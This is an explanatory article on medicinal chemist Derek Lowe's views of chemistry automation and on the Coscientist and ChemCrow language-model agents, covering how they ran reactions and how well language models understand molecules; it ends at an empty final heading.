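# Derek Lowe on language models, Coscientist and autonomous chemistry labs

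## Lowe's view of chemistry machines before the language-model agents

Derek Lowe is an American medicinal chemist, which means he designs and makes molecules intended to become drugs. He was born in Arkansas, earned a doctorate in organic chemistry at Duke University and then went to Germany on a research fellowship. Since 1989 he has worked for several large pharmaceutical companies on drugs against diseases including schizophrenia, Alzheimer's, diabetes and osteoporosis, according to his author page, Chemistry World's *Derek Lowe*. He has written the blog In the Pipeline since 2002, making him one of the first to blog from inside the drug industry, and he writes a column for Chemistry World, the magazine of Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry. Chemists have good reason to read him on automation, because the machines would take over parts of his own job, and because he has heard promises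 about computers in drug discovery throughout his career and remembers how the earlier ones turned out.

Lowe had been commenting for years on software that plans chemistry and robots that carry it out when, in 2023, chemists began to publish agents built on large language models. These models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In an agent, the model picks an action, receives the result and picks again until it finishes a task. One such agent, Coscientist, planned and ran real reactions.

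### Where machines fit into drug discovery

A drug project usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body (most often a protein) that the drug should act on, and a "hit", a compound that shows some sign of acting on it. Chemists then design a batch of related molecules, make them, test them for binding to the target and for properties such as solubility, and use the results to design the next batch. Computers have not removed the need to make the molecules. A writer in Chemistry World who chaired a conference programme on lab automation called drug discovery "still largely a numbers game", because chemists must physically make many compounds to learn how structure relates to biological activity.

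By early 2023 machines had taken over some parts of this cycle much more than others. Testing was the most automated, since biologists had adopted large liquid-handling robots early. Nessa Carson, a digital chemist who wrote a guide to lab automation for Chemistry World in February 2023, explained that chemists could not simply borrow those robots because most tolerate only mild solvents, while synthesis may need highly reactive chemicals, an oxygen-free atmosphere and constant stirring of solids in liquids. Some of the making was automated too. Carousels fed samples into the instruments that confirm a molecule's structure, machines ran the columns that purify it, and robots could set up dozens of small reactions side by side. But the review *Automation of Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* (2020) found that, after three decades of attempts, many synthesis tasks in medicinal chemistry were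 still manual.

Lowe wrote about gradual changes in laboratory work around the middle of 2019, in his Chemistry World column *The silent rise of the robots*. He described looking at photographs of old laboratories and repeatedly having to correct his picture of the work, because those chemists blew much of their own glassware, distilled their own solvents and made many of their own reagents. Hardly anyone now sees the loss of those chores as a threat. Handing synthesis planning to machines is different, because chemists consider it one of the most intellectual parts of their work.

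### Working backwards from a molecule

Chemists plan a synthesis by retrosynthesis, working backwards from the molecule they want to materials they can buy. Paracetamol, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with a hydroxyl group (oxygen and hydrogen) at one end and a nitrogen atom at the other. The nitrogen is bonded to a two-carbon piece called an acetyl group. That bond is an amide, and chemists know many reactions that form amides, so the planner splits the molecule there on paper and works out what the two pieces would have been before they joined. One is 4-aminophenol, and the other is a reactive form of the acetyl group, which acetic anhydride will supply. Both compounds are sold commercially, so the plan is complete after one step.

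Reversing the plan gives a recipe. In *A mobile robotic process chemist*, Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026) had a robot add acetic anhydride to 20 grams of 4-aminophenol in hot water, cool the mixture until the product crystallised, and filter it. The robot recovered about 57% of the theoretical amount, compared with about 60% for people following the same procedure. Even this plan depends on a judgement about where the acetic anhydride will react. It could also react with the hydroxyl group at the other end of the ring, but the recipe works because the nitrogen reacts more readily. A larger molecule may have a dozen places where something similar could go wrong, and may need ten steps instead of one.

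The number of possible plans also grows very quickly with each step. In *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, Segler, Preuss and Waller (2017) extracted rules from 12.4 million published reactions and found that more than 40,000 of the rules in their larger set could apply to an average molecule. At that rate, three steps give about 64 trillion sequences. Their program narrowed the search with a method from the Go-playing system AlphaGo. One neural network, trained on past reactions, ranks the possible cuts and keeps at most 50. A second rejects reactions that seem unlikely to work. A third, cruder and faster, follows each remaining option to the end to check whether it reaches materials that chemists can buy. The program then spends more time on the branches that did well, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Given a minute per molecule, it found routes for 92% of 497 test molecules,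 while an older search guided by hand-written rules of thumb found routes for 4%.

A route that looks good on paper may not work in a flask, so Segler and colleagues also ran a blind comparison. They showed 45 graduate-level chemists in China and Germany pairs of routes to nine drug-like molecules, one from the literature and one from the program, without saying which was which. The chemists chose the program's route 57% of the time, a difference too small to count as a real preference. This was a fair test of whether chemists could spot nonsense, the usual complaint about such software. It was a narrower test of quality, because the paired routes had to have the same number of steps and the chemists judged plausibility without running any reactions. The program could not handle natural products, the often intricate molecules that living things make, and the researchers listed predicting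 the three-dimensional arrangement of molecules as unsolved.

### "AI wins ties"

Lowe was initially wary of computers in chemistry. In *Tantalising technology* (2015) he recalled joining the industry in 1989, near the peak of an earlier enthusiasm, when his company had a room of expensive equipment labelled CADD, for computer-assisted drug design. Medicinal chemists down the hall put up their own sign for "brain-assisted drug design". He thought the field had a public relations problem because it always looked just about to work. He was equally critical of people who had decided it never would, and he suspected that the booms and busts would turn out to be small fluctuations in an upward trend.

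In 2018 he was much less patient with the doubters. The political blogger Kevin Drum quoted him at length in Mother Jones' *Here’s the Latest From the “Robots Are Taking All Our Jobs” Front*. The passage is about a retrosynthesis program that combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search and that experienced chemists had judged blind, which fits the work of Segler's group. Lowe called the result a toss-up but gave the win to the program, writing that "AI wins ties." He wrote that synthetic chemists "are going to have to get used to this", because software would soon take over retrosynthetic planning if it was not doing so already. He conceded that the program had found no route beyond a human's reach, but he expected programs to go from "good as a human" to better, and to produce routes that would make chemists ask why they had not thought of them. He thought only his own generation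 would ask this, and that the next one "won't bother".

Drum's article opens by comparing chemistry with routing, the job of working out how to fit chips onto a circuit board and connect them. Drum recalled that people did this by hand in 1984 and lost their jobs once software could do it in seconds. The comparison is Drum's, not Lowe's, as is the forecast that computers will eventually create the new molecules too. In the passage Drum quoted, Lowe predicted that chemists would lose a task, but didn't say how many would lose their jobs. The analogy also has a technical weakness, because a computer can check a board layout against the design rules with almost no effort, while a synthetic step is much harder to check. Segler and colleagues noted that this requires running the experiment or a quantum-chemical calculation that usually takes longer than the experiment would.

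The opinion letter *Accelerating compound synthesis in drug discovery* (2025) lists AI-powered synthesis planning among the tools already in use, so Lowe's 2018 forecast was right about the direction. The letter does not show whether young chemists have stopped bothering to plan routes themselves, which is a stronger claim.

Lowe considered jobs in his column *Will robots make you redundant?*, which seems to date from April 2018. It ran under the warning that smart machines could soon outpace even the best organic chemist. He began with advice he had been giving for some time, that every working scientist should be able to explain their job during a lift ride and ideally include something that would make them hard to replace.

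### Software meets hardware

His best-known line on the subject came the next year, in Cade Metz's *Making New Drugs With a Dose of Artificial Intelligence*, which the New York Times published on 5 February 2019. The article was about the victory of Google's sister company DeepMind in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Lowe said that machines were not going to replace chemists, but that "the chemists who use machines will replace those that don't." This is milder than the 2018 post because it keeps a role for people, though only for chemists who use the machines. The Hospitalist summarised the article for hospital doctors, and Healthcare IT News repeated Lowe's remark.

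In August 2019 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) joined planning software to a robot. MIT News' *Guided by AI, robotic platform automates molecule manufacture* describes how the software proposes a route, chemists turn it into a detailed recipe, and a robotic arm plugs together small reactors and separators, pumps the ingredients through and flushes the system for the next job. The team made 15 drug molecules, including aspirin, lidocaine, diazepam and warfarin, in runs of between two and 68 hours. MIT News quoted Lowe, who covered the work for Science, describing the "eventual hope" as a system that makes new compounds "with a minimum of human intervention".

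In the MIT process, the robot ran the reactions, but chemists still worked between the software and the robot. They sometimes had to go back to the bench and adjust concentrations and temperatures before the robot could start. Timothy Jamison, one of the project's leaders, explained that this was because published papers leave out too much for a machine to go straight from idea to execution.

Lowe's confidence about synthesis did not extend to all of computational chemistry. In another Chemistry World column, written in about 2019, thirty years after he started work, he returned to the subject of the old CADD room and asked why computers still could not produce drug structures at the push of a button. One of his examples was that programs struggled to calculate the energies involved when a drug molecule pushes water molecules out of the pocket where it binds. Drug molecules often have to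 do this, and moving a single water molecule can make a potent compound inactive, or the reverse. He saw no reason in principle why such calculations should fail forever, and recommended being "a long-term optimist and a short-term pessimist" and wary of anyone who claims success today. This seems consistent with his 2018 post, since he thought software was close to being able to work out how to make a molecule but still far from being able to choose which one to make.

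### The Liverpool robot

Lowe's least enthusiastic recorded comment on these machines was about a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, July 2020) describes the robot, which drove around an ordinary laboratory and worked largely with the instruments already there. It was an arm with a gripper on a wheeled base, and it navigated by laser scanning. Its task was to improve a photocatalyst, a material that uses light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot weighed out the solid catalyst, added liquids, put the vials under a lamp and carried them to an instrument that measured the hydrogen. An algorithm then chose the next mixtures. In eight days the robot ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as the one it began with.

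Lowe (2020), in *Robo-Chemist*, called this "a pretty straightforward implementation of modern reaction optimization", with a mobile robot added. Optimising a reaction means looking for the conditions that give the best result. Chemists traditionally vary one thing at a time, finding the best base, then the best solvent for that base, then the best catalyst for that pair. Carson explains that a chemist working this way may settle on a good combination and never learn that there was a better one. The modern method treats every combination as a point in one large space and searches the whole space.

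At Liverpool the search space had ten variables, including the amounts of various dyes, salts and surfactants. Trying five levels of each would take nearly ten million experiments, or about three centuries at the robot's pace. The team used a Bayesian search instead. After each batch of results, this kind of algorithm updates a statistical model that predicts the output of every untried mixture and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the next batch partly from the mixtures with the best predicted output and partly from those with the most uncertain predictions. It needs no theory of why a salt helps. People had already chosen the goal, the ingredients and the number to maximise.

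So Lowe's description fits the reasoning but leaves out the handling, which took most of the labour. Andrew Cooper, who led the project, told Chemistry World that the run involved about 6,500 separate operations and that the robot had at one stage failed several times a day. If each operation fails once in a thousand tries, the chance of completing 6,500 without a failure is about one in 700. According to ChemistryViews, the workflow took about two years to set up, though the team expected to transfer it to other problems much faster. The team also estimated that a person might need months for a similar search. Other chemists were more enthusiastic than Lowe. Lee Cronin of the University of Glasgow spoke of "cognitive abilities", which seems too generous a term for an algorithm that maximises a single number. Carson offered more practical praise, saying that 688 experiments would have put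 off even the most diligent chemist. Cooper told Chemistry World that the hardest question in research is what to work on, and that the robot didn't help with it.

### The chemist's self-image

Lowe's last piece on the subject before the language-model agents arrived was *The psychology of our future with AI*, published in Chemistry World in early 2023. It was part of a collection on AI and automation whose other articles date from February, so it probably appeared a little before the first reports of Coscientist. The line under its headline urges chemists to accept that digitalisation is changing laboratory work and to embrace the opportunity. Lowe left the technology to the other contributors and wrote about its psychological effects, which he considered important and often neglected. He observed that many people's chosen work is a significant part of their self-image. A chemist who had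 followed his 2018 advice and built a career on the one thing that made them hard to replace would feel these effects most if that thing was planning syntheses and a machine could do it too.

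## Coscientist and ChemCrow in 2023

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Four weeks later, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described an agent that used GPT-4 to plan and run chemical reactions. A Swiss and American team released a similar system, ChemCrow, also in April. In December, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account of the first agent in Nature and named it Coscientist.

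Gabe Gomes, who led the Coscientist work at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, started from a worry that his colleagues would not use the cloud lab the university was building. The lab would have $50 million of equipment, which people would operate remotely through code. In Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*, an interview from March 2026, he recalled fearing that colleagues would stay away because they would have to plan experiments without being physically involved in them. GPT-4 could let them give the lab instructions in plain English.

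### How Coscientist works

GPT-4 by itself only produces text, so Coscientist needs a way to turn text into actions. One copy of GPT-4, which the team called the Planner, receives the user's request along with standing instructions that define four commands. When the Planner writes a command, other software carries it out and returns the result as a new message. The Planner then writes its next command, and this continues until the experiment has run. The commands are:

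- GOOGLE passes a question to a second language model, which turns it into search queries, browses the pages it finds and sends back an answer.
- PYTHON runs code that the Planner has written, for example to work out how much of each chemical to use. The code runs in an isolated container so that a mistake cannot harm the user's computer.
- DOCUMENTATION looks things up in the manuals for laboratory equipment.
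- EXPERIMENT sends finished code to the equipment, or gives a written procedure to a person.

The manuals matter because GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, and laboratories buy newer equipment. The team used another OpenAI model to convert each section of a robot's manual into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the section is about. The software converts the Planner's question in the same way, finds the sections with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the Planner's input.

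Boiko and colleagues tried the system on six kinds of task. One was to write out syntheses of seven common compounds, including aspirin, paracetamol and ibuprofen. They graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark, and acknowledged that the grading was subjective. GPT-4 with web search got full marks in every trial for four of the seven compounds and was the only model to reach a 3 for ibuprofen. It did worse than some models without search on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid.

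Nitroaniline was the most revealing of the seven. The obvious plan, treating aniline with nitric acid, gives a mixture containing very little of the desired product. A better plan is to protect the nitrogen atom with an acetyl group, add the nitro group, and then remove the acetyl group. Without web search, only the GPT-4 models found a correct answer, and they did so only occasionally.

Three of the other tasks tested whether the agent could handle equipment. It found suitable functions in a cloud lab's documentation. It wrote code that ran a caffeine sample through an instrument at Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial facility, although an air bubble went in with the sample. It made a liquid-handling robot draw coloured patterns in a plate of 96 small wells. In a harder task that combined several instruments, the agent had to work out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid by measuring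 the light they absorbed. It succeeded after the researchers told it to think about how colours absorb light. The same category included the cross-couplings that made Coscientist famous. The sixth task was optimisation.

### The Suzuki and Sonogashira run

A cross-coupling joins two molecular fragments, usually with a metal catalyst. The Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions both use palladium to bond two carbon atoms. In both, one fragment typically carries a halogen atom, such as iodine or bromine, which leaves during the reaction. The other fragment carries a boron group in a Suzuki reaction, and in a Sonogashira reaction it is an alkyne, a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond.

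In their prompt, the researchers asked for both reactions and told the agent where each chemical sat in a plate. According to Chemistry World's *First GPT-4-powered AI lab assistant independently directs key organic reactions*, the plate held four aryl halides (benzene rings with a halogen attached), one alkyne, one boron compound, two palladium catalysts, two bases and a solvent.

Coscientist began by searching the web for the two reactions and their usual conditions. Over repeated runs, about half of the pages it retrieved came from Wikipedia. It then chose its chemicals, always matching the boron compound with the Suzuki reaction and the alkyne with the Sonogashira. Its choice of halide varied from run to run. In the run that Boiko and colleagues described in the preprint, it chose bromobenzene for the Suzuki reaction and iodobenzene for the Sonogashira, with triethylamine as the base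 and the more modern of the two catalysts. Over many runs, it chose iodobenzene for about two thirds of its Suzuki designs and 84% of its Sonogashira designs. It hardly ever chose chlorobenzene, which is sensible because the bond to chlorine is the hardest of the three to break. It also gave sensible reasons for its choices, such as preferring bromobenzene in some runs because it is reactive but less toxic than the iodides.

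Next, Coscientist calculated the volumes and wrote a Python program for the liquid-handling robot. The program had to control a module that heats and shakes the plate. This module had gone on sale after GPT-4's training data ended, and Coscientist got the name of one of its functions wrong. The program failed, so Coscientist looked up the module in the manual and corrected the name, and the second version ran. This is the easiest kind of mistake to fix because the software reports it at once, whereas a poor choice of solvent produces no error message.

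The team checked the products by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies each component from the masses of its fragments. One signal from the Suzuki mixture matched a pure sample of biphenyl, two benzene rings joined directly. One from the Sonogashira mixture closely matched tolane, two benzene rings with a triple bond between them. Both reactions had therefore worked, but these matches alone do not show how much product formed.

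Boiko and colleagues wrote that the run involved no human decision-making, although they moved the plates by hand. That is fair for the run itself, but people had made important decisions beforehand by picking two reactions that were likely to work and providing suitable chemicals for both. Once the agent had the right partner for a reaction, it had only 16 combinations of halide, catalyst and base to choose from. Stoughton reports in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article for the US National Science Foundation, that Boiko analysed the coupling samples after the run, although Gomes told Chemistry World that Coscientist executes experiments and analyses the results.

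The reactions were also very well known. Chemists discovered both in the 1970s, Akira Suzuki shared the 2010 Nobel prize for palladium-catalysed cross-coupling, and drug companies use these reactions routinely. Biphenyl and tolane are among their simplest products. Stoughton wrote that the system designed its procedure in under four minutes and "nailed it on the first try". That description is generous, because he describes a coding error later in the same article.

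Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto, who works on similar systems, gave Chemistry World a more balanced opinion. He was excited that information from the internet was enough to plan reactions. But he pointed out that Coscientist had not yet produced any published discoveries, and he wanted evidence that it was "very robust". The handful of reactions in the Nature paper could not provide that evidence. Gomes said the group had since run more than 1,000 in a single weekend. Outsiders had limited means of checking because Boiko and colleagues, citing safety concerns, withheld the full code, data and prompts until the United States regulates such systems. They did let the reviewers use Coscientist, and they released a simpler version.

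### The optimisation game

The sixth task tested whether the agent could learn from results. The team used two published datasets, one for Suzuki reactions and one for Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which use palladium to join carbon to nitrogen. Chemists had already measured the yield of every combination of conditions in each set. GPT-4 proposed a combination and gave a chemical reason for it. It then received the yield from the published data, rather than from a new experiment, commented on it and proposed another combination. Its 20 turns covered 5.2% of the possible combinations in the Suzuki set and 6.9% in the other, which implies about 385 and 290 combinations.

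The score for each turn, called the normalised advantage, was

(yield − average yield) ÷ (best possible yield − average yield).

If the average yield is 40% and the best is 90%, a combination that yields 65% scores 0.5. A score of 1 means the player has found the best conditions, and random guessing scores 0 on average. The team also tracked the best score so far, which never falls.

GPT-4's scores rose as the game went on, so it made some use of the results. When the researchers gave it ten random yields at the start, its first guesses improved, but it reached the same best score as without them. GPT-3.5, the older model, mostly failed to write its moves in the required format. The team also ran a standard Bayesian optimiser, the same general kind of algorithm that guided the Liverpool robot. GPT-4 beat it on both measures, and the optimiser's score per turn stayed around zero.

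This result is weaker than it sounds. Boiko and colleagues warn that the optimiser's flat line may reflect the turns it spends exploring, so they recommend comparing the best score so far. But 20 turns is a lot in a space this small. Twenty random picks would have roughly a two in three chance of including at least one of the top 5% of combinations, so even a poor strategy will often finish with a good best score. GPT-4 also began with an advantage because it was trained on a great deal of chemistry text, while the optimiser had no such training.

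GPT-4 may even have read the answers, since both sets of data appeared in 2018, well before its training text ended. The researchers could not rule this out, but argued that its first guesses would have been better if it had. That is a good argument against GPT-4 having memorised the tables, though the model could still have picked up which catalysts tend to do well. There is nothing wrong with a chemist using such knowledge, but it makes the game a poor guide to how the agent would do on a reaction that nobody had studied.

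### ChemCrow

ChemCrow gave the language model many more specialised tools. Philippe Schwaller, whose group at the Swiss university EPFL helped to develop it, says in EPFL's *An AI leap into chemical synthesis* that he chose the name because crows use tools well. The preprint by Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, described 17 tools and an agent that planned syntheses without running them. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) published the journal version in May, with 18 tools and an agent that could operate a robot.

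Language models of that period made elementary mistakes that ordinary software does not. GPT-4, for example, could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765 or turn a systematic chemical name into a structure. ChemCrow therefore gives GPT-4 a list of tools, with a description of what each does and what input it needs. GPT-4 has to write in a fixed pattern, starting with a "Thought" about how the task stands, then naming a tool under "Action" and giving the tool's input. The program interrupts the text there, runs the tool and adds the result as an "Observation". This loop repeats until GPT-4 reaches a final answer. The tools can search the literature, check prices and patents, look up hazards and predict the product of a reaction. Another tool, a specialised planner from IBM, handles retrosynthesis, so GPT-4 does not have to work out the route itself.

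One test request was to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent. ChemCrow chose DEET, obtained a route and prepared instructions for RoboRXN, IBM's remotely operated synthesis robot. The robot's software often rejects such instructions, for example because they specify too little solvent, and a person normally has to correct them. ChemCrow read the error messages and revised the procedure until the software accepted it. ChemCrow then asked the user for permission to start.

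ChemCrow made three more compounds on the robot, all known thiourea organocatalysts, which are small organic molecules that speed up reactions without a metal. All four syntheses succeeded, but they were easy. The supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* shows that each took one step, in which an amine joined to a reactive partner at 25°C or 60°C. Making DEET forms an amide, the same type of bond as in paracetamol. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the same tools could probably have got the same results by using them one at a time. ChemCrow saved the labour of learning the tools and passing results between them.

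The team's fifth compound was new. The researchers wanted a chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light, with its strongest absorption at a wavelength of 369 nanometres. At their request, ChemCrow cleaned a set of 20,247 measurements, trained a statistical model on it and used the model to choose from 35 candidates. The chosen molecule absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres. The model's typical error was 37 nanometres, so a miss of 33 is about what one would expect. The team's description, "approximately the desired property", seems fair. The robot does not seem to have made this compound, since the written procedure has two steps and uses the round-bottomed flasks and purification columns that a chemist would use at the bench.

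### GPT-4 as a judge

The ChemCrow team also compared the agent with GPT-4 working without tools, on 14 tasks that included planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining reactions. Four expert chemists graded the answers. To hide which system wrote each answer, the team shuffled the order and rewrote ChemCrow's answers in the style of an ordinary chatbot. The chemists clearly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder tasks. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* gives its average accuracy score as 9.24 out of 10, against 4.79 for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 did better on a few easy tasks, such as the syntheses of DEET and paracetamol, where it could rely on memory. Because GPT-4 had no web search, the comparison measures the value of having tools more than the value of ChemCrow's particular tools.

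The team then asked another copy of GPT-4 to grade the same answers as a teacher would, and it preferred GPT-4's. Bran and colleagues were surprised that the grader could not tell clearly wrong answers from ChemCrow's.

Their best example is Takemoto's catalyst, one of three catalysts the robot made. ChemCrow proposed a one-step route, which worked. GPT-4 proposed six steps, several of which needlessly added and then removed protecting groups, and the route did not lead to the catalyst. The expert chemists rated ChemCrow's answer highly, but the GPT-4 judge graded the six-step route higher and wrote that it "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

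Bran and colleagues think the GPT-4 judge rewarded answers that were fluent and looked complete because it lacked the knowledge to check the chemistry. This is plausible, since a model that can't detect an error in a route while writing it is unlikely to detect it while grading. The judge may also have given higher marks to answers in its own style, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because GPT-4 was both judge and contestant. Either way, the result showed that GPT-4 could not replace expensive human graders in chemistry, where a wrong answer can be longer and more polished than the right one.

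Tools did not remove every error from ChemCrow either. The team ran one task five times, asking what happens when an alkyne is hydrogenated with each of two palladium catalysts. The prediction tool gave the right products every time. But in two runs, GPT-4 misread the text code for one product as containing a double bond, and so drew the wrong conclusion about the chemistry.

### Lowe and the two agents

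No statement by Lowe about Coscientist or ChemCrow has been found, though he may have discussed them on his blog. *Advances in Autonomous Chemical Research* (Le, 2025), a student's post on the blog of a cheminformatics course in Strasbourg, describes Coscientist and ends by "echoing the words of Derek Lowe" on chemists who use machines. Le took the quotation from a review published in 2020. Lowe said it in 2019, four years before Coscientist existed, so he was not commenting on the system, although the post can give that impression.

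Lowe's earlier comments suggest some standards for judging the two agents, but the results are inferences and he might not agree with them. In the 2018 post that Mother Jones quoted, he accepted a tie with published routes in a blind comparison as good enough. Neither agent passed a test like that. Coscientist's planning test used seven familiar compounds and had no human competitor. ChemCrow's graders worked blind, but they compared it with GPT-4, and its routes came from IBM's planner. The agents also didn't find the kind of surprising route that he expected from later programs.

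The agents come closer to the "eventual hope" Lowe described in 2019, for a system that makes new compounds with minimal human intervention. Coscientist and ChemCrow wrote their own detailed instructions for the robot and corrected them when the equipment's software rejected them. In the MIT system he was discussing, chemists still wrote those instructions. This is an advance, even though the agents did it only for simple reactions. But the compounds they made on robots were all known, and the one new compound seems to have needed a chemist at the bench.

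Coscientist and ChemCrow did little to help chemists decide what to make, the problem Lowe considered further from a solution. Boiko and colleagues did ask their agent to develop a new anticancer drug. It looked up current trends, selected a target and a type of molecule, and planned a synthesis, but nobody made the compound or tested it on cancer cells.

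## Whether language models understand chemistry

When GPT-4 graded ChemCrow's answers, it rated a polished route that failed above a plain one that worked. Lowe has a similar complaint about language models in general. On the podcast The Chain (2025), he told the protein designer Christopher Bahl that the improvements he had seen were in "even more facile and convincing bullshit". He argued that people assume anything that handles language must be intelligent, so they credit chatbots with a mind that the programs don't have.

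A model that correctly names the product of a reaction may have worked it out from the molecules or may be recalling it from a textbook, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that the model understands chemistry. It can answer factual questions from memory, but memory is less help with the structure of an unfamiliar molecule and no help with a result that was unpublished when its training ended. Chemists have tested models on all three kinds of question.

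### What Lowe has said

Lowe's opinion of the technology is more favourable than that remark suggests. In a late 2024 Chemistry World column, *Large language models are great, but they don't speak to me*, he accepted his reputation as a sceptic but called that year's Nobel prizes for machine learning well deserved. The line under the headline refers to AI's "tremendous achievements". However, the physics prize honoured early work on neural networks, and the chemistry prize honoured protein design and the prediction of protein structures, not chatbots.

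He made a similar distinction on The Chain. He thought the language-model approach suited proteins, which have far fewer "words" than human language and a tighter grammar. Even for proteins, people disagree about how much the models rely on memory. General-purpose models can now predict some protein structures, but Ouyang argued in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (December 2026) that they do it from memory.

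To describe human language, Lowe used Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", about a library that holds every possible book. Its books contain every truth that words can express, every convincing falsehood and far more gibberish. Lowe thought language models had filtered out the gibberish but could not separate the convincing falsehoods from the truths. He also proposed a "conservation of knowledge", the idea that rearranging existing text never produces anything new. At best, he said, a model may point people to something they had missed. He seems to welcome that kind of help. Chemistry World's list of his columns, *In the pipeline from Derek Lowe*, includes one about the flood of scientific papers with the line "let's embrace assistance".

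### Recalling facts

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) compared models with chemists on a set of questions called ChemBench. It has 2,788 questions, some from university exams and others generated from chemical databases, and about nine in ten are multiple choice. At least two scientists besides the contributor checked each question. Nineteen chemists answered 236 of the questions and could use tools such as web search for some of them. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist.

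The chemists were not very senior. Of the 16 who described their experience, 13 were doctoral students. The questions also covered all of chemistry, which favours a model that has read about the whole field over a person who has specialised. On questions from a German certification exam about restricted chemicals, GPT-4 got 71% right and the chemists got 3%. This shows that the chemists had not studied the regulations, but it is little evidence of how well they or GPT-4 understand chemistry.

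The models also missed facts that chemists look up in specialised databases. A system that could search scientific papers did not solve the problem, probably because the papers do not contain those facts.

A more serious weakness was that most of the models were poor at estimating when they were likely to be wrong. Mirza and colleagues asked several of them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On seven safety questions, GPT-4 gave an average rating of 4 to the six it got wrong and 1 to the one it got right. That is too few questions to show that GPT-4 was generally more confident when it was wrong, but across the full set some models' ratings were not meaningfully related to whether their answers were correct. Kevin Jablonka, one of the researchers, warned in the University of Jena's *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* about models that give wrong answers "with high conviction".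 The human experts hesitated more often. This is good evidence for Lowe's point about convincing falsehoods, at least for models from 2024.

The models also lacked the judgment that medicinal chemists develop with experience. The team showed them 1,000 pairs of molecules and asked which molecule in each pair they would pursue in an early drug project. Chemists at a drug company had already answered the same question and agreed with one another reasonably well. The models often matched the chemists' choices no better than guessing would.

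### Reading a molecule

Language models usually receive molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text. For example, 4-chlorophenol, a ring of six carbon atoms with a hydroxyl group and a chlorine atom on opposite sides, can be written as `Oc1ccc(cc1)Cl`. The O is the oxygen, each small c is a carbon in the ring, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. Parentheses enclose a branch, and the hydrogens are implied.

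In a 2024 Practical Cheminformatics post, *Silly Things Large Language Models Do With Molecules*, Pat Walters tested whether a model could use this notation to design molecules. He gave Anthropic's Claude 37 small molecules from published drug projects and asked for 100 variants of each. Claude often just changed the end of the string. For 4-chlorophenol, that would mean replacing Cl with Br, which gives a real but unimaginative molecule.

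Claude also tried to attach "CF3", which is how chemists write a carbon with three fluorines on paper. In SMILES, a number after an atom labels a ring closure rather than counting atoms. `Oc1ccc(cc1)CF3` therefore has only one fluorine, and that fluorine starts a ring that never closes, so software rejects it. The correct version is `Oc1ccc(cc1)C(F)(F)F`. About 20% of Claude's structures contained invalid characters, and software could not read them.

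Walters tested ChatGPT on 4-chlorophenol itself, asking how many signals the molecule's hydrogen atoms would produce in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that distinguishes atoms by their surroundings. The molecule has five hydrogens, one on the oxygen and four on the ring. The left and right halves of the ring are mirror images, so the four ring hydrogens form two matching pairs, and the answer is three signals. ChatGPT said there were five signals from six hydrogens. It had just answered correctly for phenol, which has six hydrogens and no chlorine, and it cited the same web page about phenol both times. Walters concluded that it had looked up the first answer and more or less copied it for the second.

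OpenAI released o1 while Lowe was finishing the post, and it got 4-chlorophenol right. It was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. But the improvement was limited. On ChemBench's questions about counting NMR signals, o1-preview got only 22% right, though it was given SMILES strings while the chemists saw drawings.

Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, tested this ability with 816 questions. The questions required short written answers, so a model could not succeed by eliminating options, and most of the tests allowed no outside software. Three reasoning models from 2025 scored between 50% and 57% at their highest settings, while non-reasoning models scored between 3% and 7%. GPT-4o counted the carbon atoms in a molecule correctly only 4% of the time. OpenAI's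 reasoning model o3-mini did so 70% to 92% of the time, depending on how long it could reason.

Their best test of understanding used the fact that one molecule has many SMILES strings. `Clc1ccc(O)cc1` is also 4-chlorophenol, but written starting from the chlorine. The order makes no difference to someone who has pictured the molecule. But o3-mini's performance at counting the bonds between two marked atoms fell by about 40% when the researchers scrambled the usual order. The standard string begins at one of the marked atoms, so a model can often estimate the distance from where the other one appears. o3-mini seems to have partly relied on this shortcut.

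However, o3-mini could work with molecular structures in ways that are hard to fake, though not reliably. Given two scrambled strings for the same molecule, it matched every atom in one to its partner in the other 56% of the time at its highest setting, while GPT-4o never did. o3-mini also wrote the correct product every time for a simple substitution reaction, but for only 18% of Suzuki couplings, the reaction Coscientist had run two years earlier. Writing the Suzuki product takes more editing of the string, so the notation may have been as much of an obstacle as the chemistry.

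A model's written reasoning does not settle whether the model understands chemistry. Runcie and colleagues thought the reasoning resembled a human chemist's, but they accept that it may not faithfully describe what the model is computing. Hocky and White (2026) wrote in *Looking back and to the future after four-plus years* that such reasoning usually has little resemblance to a person's.

### Does the model need to understand?

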